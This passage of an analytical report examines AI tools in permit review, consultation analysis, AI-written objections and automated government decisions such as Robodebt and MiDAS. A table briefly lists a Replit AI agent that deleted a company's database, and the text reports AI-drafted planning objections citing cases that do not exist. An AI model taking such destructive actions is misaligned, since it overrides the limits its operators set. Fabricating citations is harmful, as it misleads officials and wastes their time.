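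In each task, a coding agent received detailed instructions and a set of source documents. A coding agent is an AI system, originally built for programming, that can open files, search them and run commands. The agent broke the task into steps, found the relevant facts, wrote a subsection with references and revised the draft. The team scored the drafts from 1 to 5 based on structure, clarity, accuracy and references. A 3 meant the draft was partially correct, and a 5 meant it was fully correct and complete.

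The experts concluded that such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. If five hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and people still have to do 28 of them. OpenAI describes the saving as potential, and the experts based their estimate on test tasks rather than on time saved in reviews of new projects.

The benchmark also starts after much of the difficult work is over. The agent receives the relevant documents, so it does not have to decide which studies the agency needs or wait for someone to carry them out. OpenAI says the tasks leave out "the full ambiguity and discretion" of real permitting decisions. It also says a model may not point out that sources are outdated or contradict each other unless told to. Some of the apparent errors in the test came from outdated references and weak marking criteria, which the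 team corrected.

Some of the published statements may also have been in the model's training data, which would make the tasks easier than drafting a statement for a new mine. But real work could go better than the test, because an expert can correct an agent several times, and models newer than the GPT-5 generation OpenAI refers to may write better drafts.

OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks" over time. The benchmark gives little support for this. If drafting takes up a quarter of a 26-month review, cutting drafting time by 15% shortens the review by about one month. Even instant drafting would leave more than 19 months of other work and waiting.

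PNNL's *PermitAI*, a presentation by the project team, claims larger gains from other PermitAI tools. It reports a gain of around 50% in research from tools that search and answer questions about more than 140,000 old review documents, and an average time saving of 94% from a tool that separates, summarises and sorts public comments. It lists both figures as feedback from beta testing and does not explain how the team measured them.

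The 94% saving also applies only to the work done before officials answer the comments. If sorting the comments takes 50 hours and writing the answers takes 200, the tool saves 47 of the 250 hours, or about 19%.

### Finding mistakes before the application arrives

Several American cities have tried CivCheck, a tool meant to reduce delays caused by missing information in building permit applications. Officers cannot remove these delays by working faster. The applicant uploads the plans, and the software compares them with local rules. It lists missing items and possible violations, then guides the applicant through the corrections before a city reviewer opens the file.

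Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, reports results from Honolulu, where a review cycle starts when an official examines an application. If the official finds a problem, they send it back to the applicant for correction and then review it again. Avoiding one cycle can therefore save weeks, although the official may spend only a few hours on it.

| Measure in Honolulu | Before, or without CivCheck | After, or with CivCheck | Who reported it |
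|---|---|---|---|
| Average review cycles, one- and two-family homes | 3.4 | 1.4 | City |
| Average corrections per application | 23.5 | 7.7 | City and company |
| Average time in the permitting process | 73 days | 32.5 days | City and company |
| Median wait for a new building permit | About 4.2 months | 2.5 months | Honolulu Civil Beat |

The news organisation Civil Beat made its own count, comparing the nine months from August to April with the same months a year earlier. It found a 40% fall in elapsed time, from which the table's 4.2 months is calculated. This count is good evidence that elapsed time did fall in Honolulu, because Civil Beat's journalists neither built nor bought the software.

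The evidence that CivCheck caused the fall is weaker. The city also replaced its decades-old permit system with a new online platform, HNL Build. In an anonymous survey of more than 150 employees, about half the staff, almost all the responses about the platform were negative, and many respondents wanted the old system back. The platform could have slowed the work at first and sped it up later, so its effect is hard to separate from CivCheck's.

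The comparison of corrections has a different weakness. Applicants who used CivCheck might have needed fewer corrections anyway, because they may have been better organised or had simpler projects. A city could address this by offering the tool to randomly chosen applicants and comparing everyone offered it with everyone who was not.

The measured delay also depends on when the city starts counting. If an architect spends two weeks fixing problems that CivCheck found, and the city counts only from when she submits the corrected plans, its statistics omit those two weeks. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who runs Honolulu's permitting department, says applicants account for at least half of the time the process takes. The city should therefore start counting when an applicant first uploads plans to CivCheck.

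In Seattle's pilot, intake review took about 50% fewer days on average, and each review needed 35% fewer rounds of correction. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that the AI tool was 87% accurate in finding completeness problems and 92% accurate in assessing compliance with design rules.

An accuracy of 87% means about 13 errors in every 100 checks. When the tool misses a problem, the city still sends the application back later, much as before. A false alarm makes the applicant spend time changing an acceptable drawing, and the city may never record that time. Seattle concluded that it was not ready to adopt the tool fully, although in June 2026 it was still exploring funding and support for such tools.

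In March, Denver's council approved a contract of about $4.6 million over five years for an AI platform that checks plans. About 37% of applications there pass in the first round, and the city wants to raise this to 80%. Sequeira gives no results since the platform's launch. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, said local architects and developers had told her that AI might not be ready for complex zoning rules and unusual sites.

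Denver should also report how many applications eventually receive a permit and how long that takes. The first-round acceptance rate can rise because the city checks less strictly, or because the tool discourages people with difficult projects from applying. Neither change would help an applicant build anything.

A 2026 study of apartment projects in Los Angeles, which Sequeira also reports, estimated that approving projects 25% faster could have increased the rate of housing production by almost 24% between 2010 and 2022. The estimate includes homes that would have been finished sooner and projects that developers would have started only because approval was faster. This gives cities a good reason to try AI permitting tools, but the study did not test any.

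### Months saved on nuclear licences

Basia Sall, chief data officer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said AI was cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews, the largest saving in elapsed time that any official has claimed for these tools (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She also said the agency was testing how far automated tools could improve its work.

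Changes other than AI could also have shortened the commission's reviews. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to license reactors more efficiently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines, including a maximum of 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor. In response, managers could save months by moving staff to urgent cases or asking for fewer studies, even if AI saved no time.

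A comparison group would be hard to find, because the commission receives few reactor applications and their designs differ. The commission could still run comparisons on smaller tasks, such as having two teams search the same past reviews for relevant safety findings, one with AI and one without, and recording how long each team took and what it missed. That would show whether the tool helps with searching, but not how many months it takes off a licence.

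### Designing a better test in England

The next phase of PlanAssist could provide much better evidence than any of these trials. In October 2026 the government added 12 councils: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses live applications. If it goes well, the government wants to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, but councils can decline.

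Simply comparing decision times before and after the introduction of PlanAssist would be misleading, because decisions could get faster even at a council that never uses it. New national rules that came into force on 31 October 2026 allow only officers to decide householder applications, so a case that might have waited weeks for a committee meeting no longer has to. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026), an article from a law firm, explains that the rules also cover applications already in progress. The government also says it has recruited 420 planners.

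The ministry could use the three groups to avoid this problem. If it drew lots to decide which councils started first, it could compare them with those still waiting during the same months, when the new rules would apply to both. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, would cost little extra because the councils are joining in stages anyway. The ministry would still need to interpret the comparison carefully because, according to the law firm, some councils are refusing to adopt the new rules.

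The main measure should be the time from a household's first submission to its final outcome, including any resubmission. Urbanist Architecture warns that a faster system may simply refuse weak applications sooner, although it finds no evidence so far that PlanAssist does this. If each application were timed separately, a quick refusal followed by a quick approval would count as two successes.

The ministry should also count refusals that inspectors overturn on appeal. This would catch only some mistakes, because an applicant can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour who wants to challenge an approval has to go to court. A tool that wrongly recommended approval could therefore produce fewer appeals.

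Successful appeals are also too rare for a trial to detect a problem quickly. Suppose inspectors overturn 1% of a council's decisions. A trial would need about 7,700 decisions with PlanAssist and another 7,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more to allow for similarities among applications to the same council.

Experienced planners could find mistakes sooner by reviewing a random sample of decisions, without knowing which ones involved AI. They would look at both refusals and approvals, check each site's constraints in the original records, and note any valid objection that the officer's report had left out. About 430 files in each group would be enough to detect a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10% with the same confidence.

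The ministry has the best chance to run this comparison during the 12-month phase. Once any council can choose PlanAssist, the first to adopt it may be those with the best records and most capable staff, and they might have made decisions faster than other councils even without it.

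## AI on both sides of consultation: reading comments and writing them

PlanAssist and the American permit tools mostly help with the application itself. Other tools help officials with the comments that arrive during a consultation, and the people who send those comments can now use AI to write them. If residents use AI to write more and longer objections while a council uses it to summarise them, the wait may not get shorter, and some comments may never have a human reader.

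### How software sorts responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Officials usually read a sample of the responses to write a list of themes, then read every response and note which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI (the government team behind Extract), uses a large language model to do much of this work.

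DSIT's *Consult*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025 while the tool was still in development, sets out the process in detail. It has three main stages:

1. **Consult generates themes.** It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, lists the themes in one batch of responses after another, merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally.
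2. **Officials approve the themes.** They can merge, split, rename, add or remove them.
3. **Consult assigns responses to themes.** It goes through every response again and gives each one any number of themes, including none, with a reason for the choice.

A dashboard then counts how often each theme came up. The tool can go wrong at the first stage by leaving a theme off the list, or at the third by failing to match a response to a listed theme. Leaving a theme off does more damage because it affects everyone who raised it.

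### What an F1 score of 0.76 means

Makinson and colleagues tested Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials looked at the themes Consult had assigned to each response and corrected them where they disagreed. The evaluators then used the F1 score to compare Consult's original assignments with the corrected ones.

The F1 score combines two others. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer agreed with. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. The formula is

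F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Take two invented responses about cosmetic procedures:

| Reviewer's themes | Consult's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, training, cost | Safety, training | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Safety, training | Safety, training, cost | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.8 |

Consult missed a theme in the first response and added a wrong one in the second, and the scores are the same. But a missed theme is usually worse for the respondent, because officials may never learn that the respondent raised the point. Misses were also the more common error in the Scottish test, where reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times.

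The average F1 score across all responses was 0.76, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Reviewers left the themes unchanged in 60% of responses. A score of 1 is unrealistic because people also disagree about themes. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts, and that the corrections barely changed the rankings. Themes moved by only about one place on average, but the top two swapped places on the question the paper uses as an illustration. Consult had counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329.

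### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. The department built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and has used it on about 200,000 responses. The F1 score was 0.75 when people and the tool assigned themes separately, and 0.93 when staff corrected the tool's output, as in Scotland.

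The tool's influence on staff probably explains part of that gap, but the two tests also differed in other ways. They used different questions, crowdsourced workers had helped prepare some of the blind test's answers, and the staff who made the live corrections knew the policy better. Even so, 0.75 is the safer guide to how closely the tool matches an independent reader.

For the Incubator for AI's larger *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked samples of responses to a consultation on reforming disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. These scores don't clearly show that Consult does better than people, because they come from separate phases of the test and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases.

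Results from a campaign about the same reforms suggest that scores depended heavily on the phase. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second, Consult scored 0.86 against one reviewer. Improvements to the tool alone are unlikely to explain the increase. The reviewers may have been stricter in the first phase, or the themes may have been less clear. A fair comparison would use the same responses and themes throughout and hide Consult's answers from the reviewers.

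### What the tools miss and misread

The Department for Transport also tested whether its tool could produce a good list of themes without help. Across 11 questions, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75%. For individual questions, the figure ranged from 57% to 85%. Only half of the tool's themes matched a human one. The test could not show whether the rest were inventions, trivial points or real themes that people had missed. In live use, where staff reviewed the list and read a random sample of responses, the tool's original list contained 90% of the themes they finally approved.

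The tool sometimes "read too much between the lines", according to the evaluation, and assigned themes that a response only hinted at. It also misread the sentiment of some responses, which could lead to an opponent being counted as a supporter. The Department for Transport had hoped to find doubtful cases by using the probabilities that the language model attached to its answers. But these were always near 100%, even when reviewers thought the model was wrong, so staff could not use them to decide which responses to check.

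The tool gives a range for how common each theme is, such as 20% to 24%. The department calculates the range by repeatedly drawing new samples from the sorted responses, so it reflects chance variation in who replied but doesn't account for any misreading by the tool.

In Scotland, Consult rarely labelled a response as fitting none of the themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers, who added it to 14% of responses. In about a third of those cases, they replaced "No Reason Given" with "Other" because they found a clear reason that Consult had not identified. Not all of the additions corrected errors by Consult, since some reviewers used "Other" for negative comments in general or had forgotten that a suitable theme existed. The reviewers also realised later that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list, so much of the loss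 came from shortening that list, a job that Consult and the officials had shared.

Both organisations checked whether their tools worked less well for some groups. The Department for Transport compared accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language for 3,612 responses to three questions, and found no systematic bias. But the respondents came from an online research panel, and only 11 were aged 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications. People in these groups may be more likely to write in ways that lead a model to make errors. The department did not test for bias in the list of themes.

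The Incubator for AI had better data on disability because it used responses to a real consultation. Consult scored 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who did not. Reviewers marked nearly the same share of each group's responses as fitting none of the themes, which suggests that the themes covered both groups about equally well.

### Hours saved and weeks of preparation

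Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. Consult's F1 scores against two groups of reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

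The press release also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, and that the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group on each response, while each group could match only the other.

Campaign groups such as Surfers Against Sewage collected all but 1,769 of the 50,114 responses that the Independent Water Commission (2025) received. Those 1,769 came through the commission's website, by email or by post. Staff merged answers from the two largest campaign surveys with the others wherever the questions matched. They considered 4,146 responses from two other campaigns separately because these did not follow the commission's questions.

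The commission's policy experts individually read long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. That makes sense for technical documents that do not follow the questionnaire, but it also meant that organisations able to write one were sure of an expert reader, while software may have handled most of the reading of online form responses.

Local councils have tried a similar tool on their development plans. The University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge Shared Planning developed PlanAI, which matches each comment, or part of one, to a policy or chapter of the plan and then summarises the comments on each one. Its first trial covered three consultations on supplementary guidance, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Summarising the responses took 16 minutes with the tool, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

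Five more planning authorities then tested PlanAI and reported efficiency gains of around 90%. But MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) warns that this figure covers only one part of a longer process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool before they could use the results. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, the tool matched some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports also didn't show which issues had drawn many comments and which only a few.

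The original trial saved about 18 hours, so two weeks of preparation for a consultation of that size would have taken far more time than it saved. But full local plans attract many more comments, and a council can reuse much of what it learns about preparing data. Greenwich had only three months to process the responses and revise its plan, so saving even a few weeks would have been useful.

Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of AI summaries. Around 5% of respondents to its latest local plan consultation did so, and officers analysed their responses by hand. This manual work takes little time in total, but it makes up much of the time still needed once AI handles the other responses. If 5% of respondents had opted out of the first trial, and their responses had been typical, officers would have needed about 55 minutes for them and the tool about 15 minutes for the rest.

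The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. The figure relies on rough estimates of costs and staff time. For the projects completed so far, the department also assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly. Yet it acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample when a consultation is very large. In those cases the tool produces a fuller analysis, but part of the estimated saving is the cost of work that officials would not have done.

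### Has anyone heard a comment that a machine sorted?

Under *Moseley v Haringey*, English law requires an authority to take consultation responses into account conscientiously, but it does not require a minister to read every one. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' summaries, as long as they learn enough to consider everything legally relevant. Decision-makers have long worked from summaries, but there may now be responses that no official has read either.

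DSIT acknowledged legal concerns in its 2025 record about using AI while making sure officials read and consider all responses appropriately. A court would probably care less about who sorted the responses than about whether the decision-maker saw everything important. A summary that left out the only evidence of a flood risk could be unlawful whether a person or a machine wrote it, but an official who had read the original response might have caught the omission.

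Software should be compared with how people actually handle large consultations, including the mistakes they make. In an early test of Consult, human reviewers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. If officials would otherwise have read only a sample, software that processes every response may give a typical respondent a better chance of having some influence.

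Rare but decisive points are harder to protect, because random checks are likely to miss them. Suppose that 5 of 15,000 people responding to a road scheme know that a culvert floods, and that the tool leaves this off its list of themes. If officials check the list by reading 200 responses at random, they have only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the five. They have a 95% chance of seeing a theme that 1.5% of people mention.

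The Department for Transport's tool tries to solve this problem by listing what the department calls "golden insights", rare points that matter for the policy. The tool's original lists contained 90% of the 749 golden insights that staff approved in live use. But staff approved them after seeing the tool's list and reading a random sample. If the list and the sample had both missed the culvert, it would not have counted as an error. A better test would add known facts to a few responses in an old consultation and count how many the tool found.

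Greater Cambridge has tried a different check, in which software summarises each comment and the respondent can correct the summary before sending it. Respondents know what they meant, and correcting one summary takes them little time, whereas checking thousands would take officers weeks. However, people with poor English or little confidence may accept a bad summary, and the council would still need to make sure their point reached the final report.

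### Deliberation run by AI

Some researchers and governments use software to help people consider one another's views, instead of only sorting the comments they submit. On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves less room for arguments. The software groups people who vote alike and finds statements that win support across the groups. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to help work out how to regulate Uber.

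In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran one of the largest Polis exercises in the United States, asking residents about the area's future. Nearly 8,000 took part and cast more than a million votes, and Jigsaw, a Google unit, used AI to summarise the results. Unlike comment letters, the votes give officials evidence of what other residents think of each idea. But the participants still chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of residents.

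*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system designed to write a statement that a whole group can support. Each participant first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings, as in an election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In the experiments, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

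These methods could help correct the skew towards opponents of new housing that Einstein and colleagues found at planning meetings in Massachusetts. A council could invite a random sample of residents to deliberate, including renters who would never attend a planning meeting. This would be most useful when the council is writing a local plan and has to choose between goals.

Deliberation is less suitable for discovering that one street floods, because most participants would have no opinion about it and a statement written to suit everyone might leave it out. Deliberation also doesn't give a hearing to the tenant whose windows a new block would darken. A council could therefore use deliberation to settle its general aims, but would still have to consult the people each project affects.

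### When the public uses AI too

People who once gave up on a form or a complaint can now ask a chatbot to write it. This reduces their administrative burden, and many of them will have a good case. But agencies planned their staffing for the number of people who used to finish without that help. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that results from people's use of AI and strains the service.

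The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government. Language models found and drafted cases, and people checked them. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. The search identified 2,288 candidate services, from which 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

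In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write sophisticated text with little effort, and almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. These percentages describe only the cases the researchers found, not how common flooding is across public services.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surges. Demand also changes when governments change their policies or the economy weakens, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers argue that all the attributions could be wrong only through many independent mistakes. But the mistakes might not be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and those with a backlog may find AI a convenient explanation. The method probably also misses real cases,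 since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a short form that AI filled in.

Three of the examples show how varied flooding can be:

- **Germany.** Some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.
- **Australia.** The federal government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.
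- **Japan.** During a consultation on the national energy plan, the authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Officials also dismissed responses in batches.

The German example also shows that a surge is not necessarily abuse. The courts had more work partly because fewer people were giving up. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances of winning, but if the success rate stayed the same while cases rose by 55%, the number of people who won benefits they were owed also rose by 55%.

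Japan's approach is risky for consultations in particular because blocking an address can also shut out other people who share the connection, such as colleagues in an office. Officials who dismiss a batch of similar letters may also miss a new fact that one sender has added.

### Fast friction or equal access

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, mostly with small measures. Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into four groups:

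| Response | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, limits per person, appointments in person | Quick to introduce | Keeps out people with good cases |
| Reduce the expected benefit | Smaller payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Still works as AI improves | Usually needs legislation and may conflict with the service's purpose |
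| Redesign the service | Structured forms, digital identity checks, help without an application | Can make the service easier to use | Can take years |
| Use AI to process requests | Sorting, replying, deciding routine cases | Can handle large increases | Legal limits, bias and dependence on suppliers |

They expect friction to be enough to stop most flooding, as it has been in earlier surges. An office with a sudden backlog can raise a fee if it already has a payment system, but it cannot build a new digital service in a month. They worry that governments will therefore choose friction by default and keep out the people AI had helped.

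Suppose a council charged £30 to comment on a planning application. A homeowner who expects a new building to reduce the value of his house by £10,000 would pay, but a tenant who knows that the site floods and has little to gain might not. The council would receive fewer comments, but the fee would select them by what people could afford and stood to lose, which has little to do with whether they were right.

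Limiting each person to one comment is fairer, and digital identity checks would make the limit enforceable. This would stop one person from sending 500 letters under different names, but not from sending a single letter of 100 pages, so councils may need to limit length as well. They would have to allow exceptions, because a serious objection to a large scheme can require technical evidence.

Governments had introduced AI tools of their own in 21 of the 84 cases. In one, officials used AI to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments from consultations on English local plans. In such a consultation, one AI system may write a letter that another summarises, with people closely involved only at the start and end.

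### Objections to order

Several companies sell AI tools that write planning objections. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objecting by likely impact and drafts a letter. A lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing earlier cases and appeal decisions that did not exist.

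The best argument for these tools is that planning rules favour people who know the right language. Planning consultants have always been able to tell a neighbour to write about loss of light, noise or road safety instead of the value of his house. If a cheap tool gives the same advice to a tenant who can't afford a consultant, it makes the procedure fairer. It could also save officers time by steering people away from complaints that the council must ignore.

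The tools could also help people disguise their reasons. A resident who does not want new neighbours can ask for every plausible ground of objection and get several pages on drainage, parking and bats. An officer has to consider each point, even though the resident may care about none of them. The officer may also need half an hour to find out that a cited case does not exist, when the false citation took a second to generate.

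In English planning, the number of distinct points raised may affect officers' workload more than the number of letters. Officers judge the planning reasons rather than how many people wrote in, so a hundred letters making the same point about parking need one answer, while a single letter raising 40 separate issues could need 40. The same applies to US environmental reviews.

Longer letters also reduce the time that tools like Consult save. Scottish reviewers needed a median of 23 seconds to check a response, but the responses that took them more than a minute averaged only 138 words. If objections grow to 1,000 words, officials will either spend several minutes on each or stop checking them properly. Waits grow quickly in an office working near capacity, so even a modest increase in work per case could cancel the gain from faster summaries.

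Nobody yet knows whether AI will change who takes part. If AI makes letters easier to write, it might bring in renters, younger people and those who find official English difficult. But the end of remote participation in Californian council meetings did not clearly change the mix of speakers, so convenience may matter less than motive. The neighbours of a new building still have the strongest reason to use an objection tool. Councils could learn more by asking respondents whether they rent or own, how old they are and whether they used AI, provided the answers did not affect how officers treated the comment.

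Consultations that rank themes by popularity are more vulnerable to AI-written responses. The Department for Transport already tells its staff that people choose whether to respond, and that theme counts therefore do not measure public opinion. Once anyone can use AI to produce a hundred differently worded letters in a few minutes, the counts will not reliably measure even the opinions of those who took part, unless the department can verify who they are.

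A structured form would deal with both length and disguise by asking people to choose from the valid planning grounds and explain each in a few lines. It would also make responses easier to sort, with or without AI. But it would miss points its designers did not expect, which provide much of the value of consultation. To catch these, a council could include one open question asking what the respondent knows about the site that the application leaves out, and have an officer read every answer.

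## What happened when decisions were carried out automatically

When software makes or carries out decisions, or officials approve its output in bulk, one mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone examines a single case. The best-documented examples come from welfare, public spending and finance rather than permits, and only three of the six below involved AI.

| Case | What the system did | Type of system |
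|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated welfare debts | Simple arithmetic |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Found people guilty of benefit fraud | Fixed rules |
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | Marked contracts for cancellation | Language model |
| US National Endowment for the Humanities | Supplied reasons for cancelling grants | Language model |
| Knight Capital, US | Sent orders to the stock market | Conventional trading software |
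| Replit, US | Deleted a company's database | AI agent |

The two US federal cases were not fully automatic, because people made the final choice, at least formally.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over every fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's bank and insurance regulator. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

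A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. Even if she reports this correctly and the tax office correctly records A$13,000 for the year, averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system calculates that the government overpaid her by 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 each fortnight and bills her for 13 × 200 = A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

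Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim benefits for only part of a year.

Under Robodebt, nobody had to establish what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights before raising a debt. Recipients had to disprove the debt, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says some could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Officials were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying these people in their files often lapsed.

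*Accountability and justice*, a report from an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the later royal commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

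According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. During that time, a tribunal repeatedly ruled against the use of averaging in individual cases. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal (The New Daily, 2023).

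The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims and cancelled every debt based on averaging.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

In October 2013, Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million system for processing unemployment claims. Until August 2015, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. According to Michigan Public (2016), Michigan's Auditor General found that the state unemployment agency never notified many of the people it accused, so they had no chance to correct a mistake before being penalized.

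Michigan charged people penalties of four times the amount it said they had wrongly received, the highest rate in the country. Many of the accused faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars. Government Technology reports that the state also took money from their wages and seized their tax refunds.

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That rate covers only the reviewed cases, though news reports often apply it to the whole system. A second review covered about 28,000 further cases, and the state had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud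 determinations* (2017).

If that share held for all 28,000, the state wrongly accused people of fraud in about 34,000 cases, or 64% of the original fraud findings.

The appeals were an early warning. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the number waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. According to Government Technology, records show that officials should have known about problems with the system's data more than a year before they began requiring a person to verify each finding.

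The state also had a financial reason not to check the accusations closely, because the agency received more income when the system accused more people. A fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored the errors for the money.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

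The errors in Robodebt and MiDAS came from fixed procedures that someone could have worked through by hand. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel, and it was much harder to see how the models reached their answers.

DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia started work at the Department of Veterans Affairs on 17 March and wrote a tool for reviewing contracts the next day. ProPublica obtained the code. The tool used a language model to judge, from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, whether the department could do without the service. Contracts the model judged unnecessary were labeled "MUNCHABLE". Lavingia instructed the model to spare direct patient care but did not explain how the department works or which contracts the law requires.

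The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. It also valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that staff later corrected these errors and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. The department also says its contracting experts and senior staff conducted several reviews.

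ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap is weak evidence of the tool's influence. The department had 76,000 contracts and cancelled nearly 600. If it had chosen those 600 at random, about 16 would have been on the tool's list. The true overlap may be much larger, since the department has not published a reliable list of cancellations. ProPublica also reported that two senators who asked for an investigation described the list the department gave Congress as "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

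Lavingia said the 30 days President Trump had allowed were too short to review the contracts by hand. But a manual review would have been possible, though expensive. At half an hour each, the 76,000 contracts would have taken 38,000 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for 230 people, and the department employs nearly 500,000.

### Humanities grants cancelled in a night

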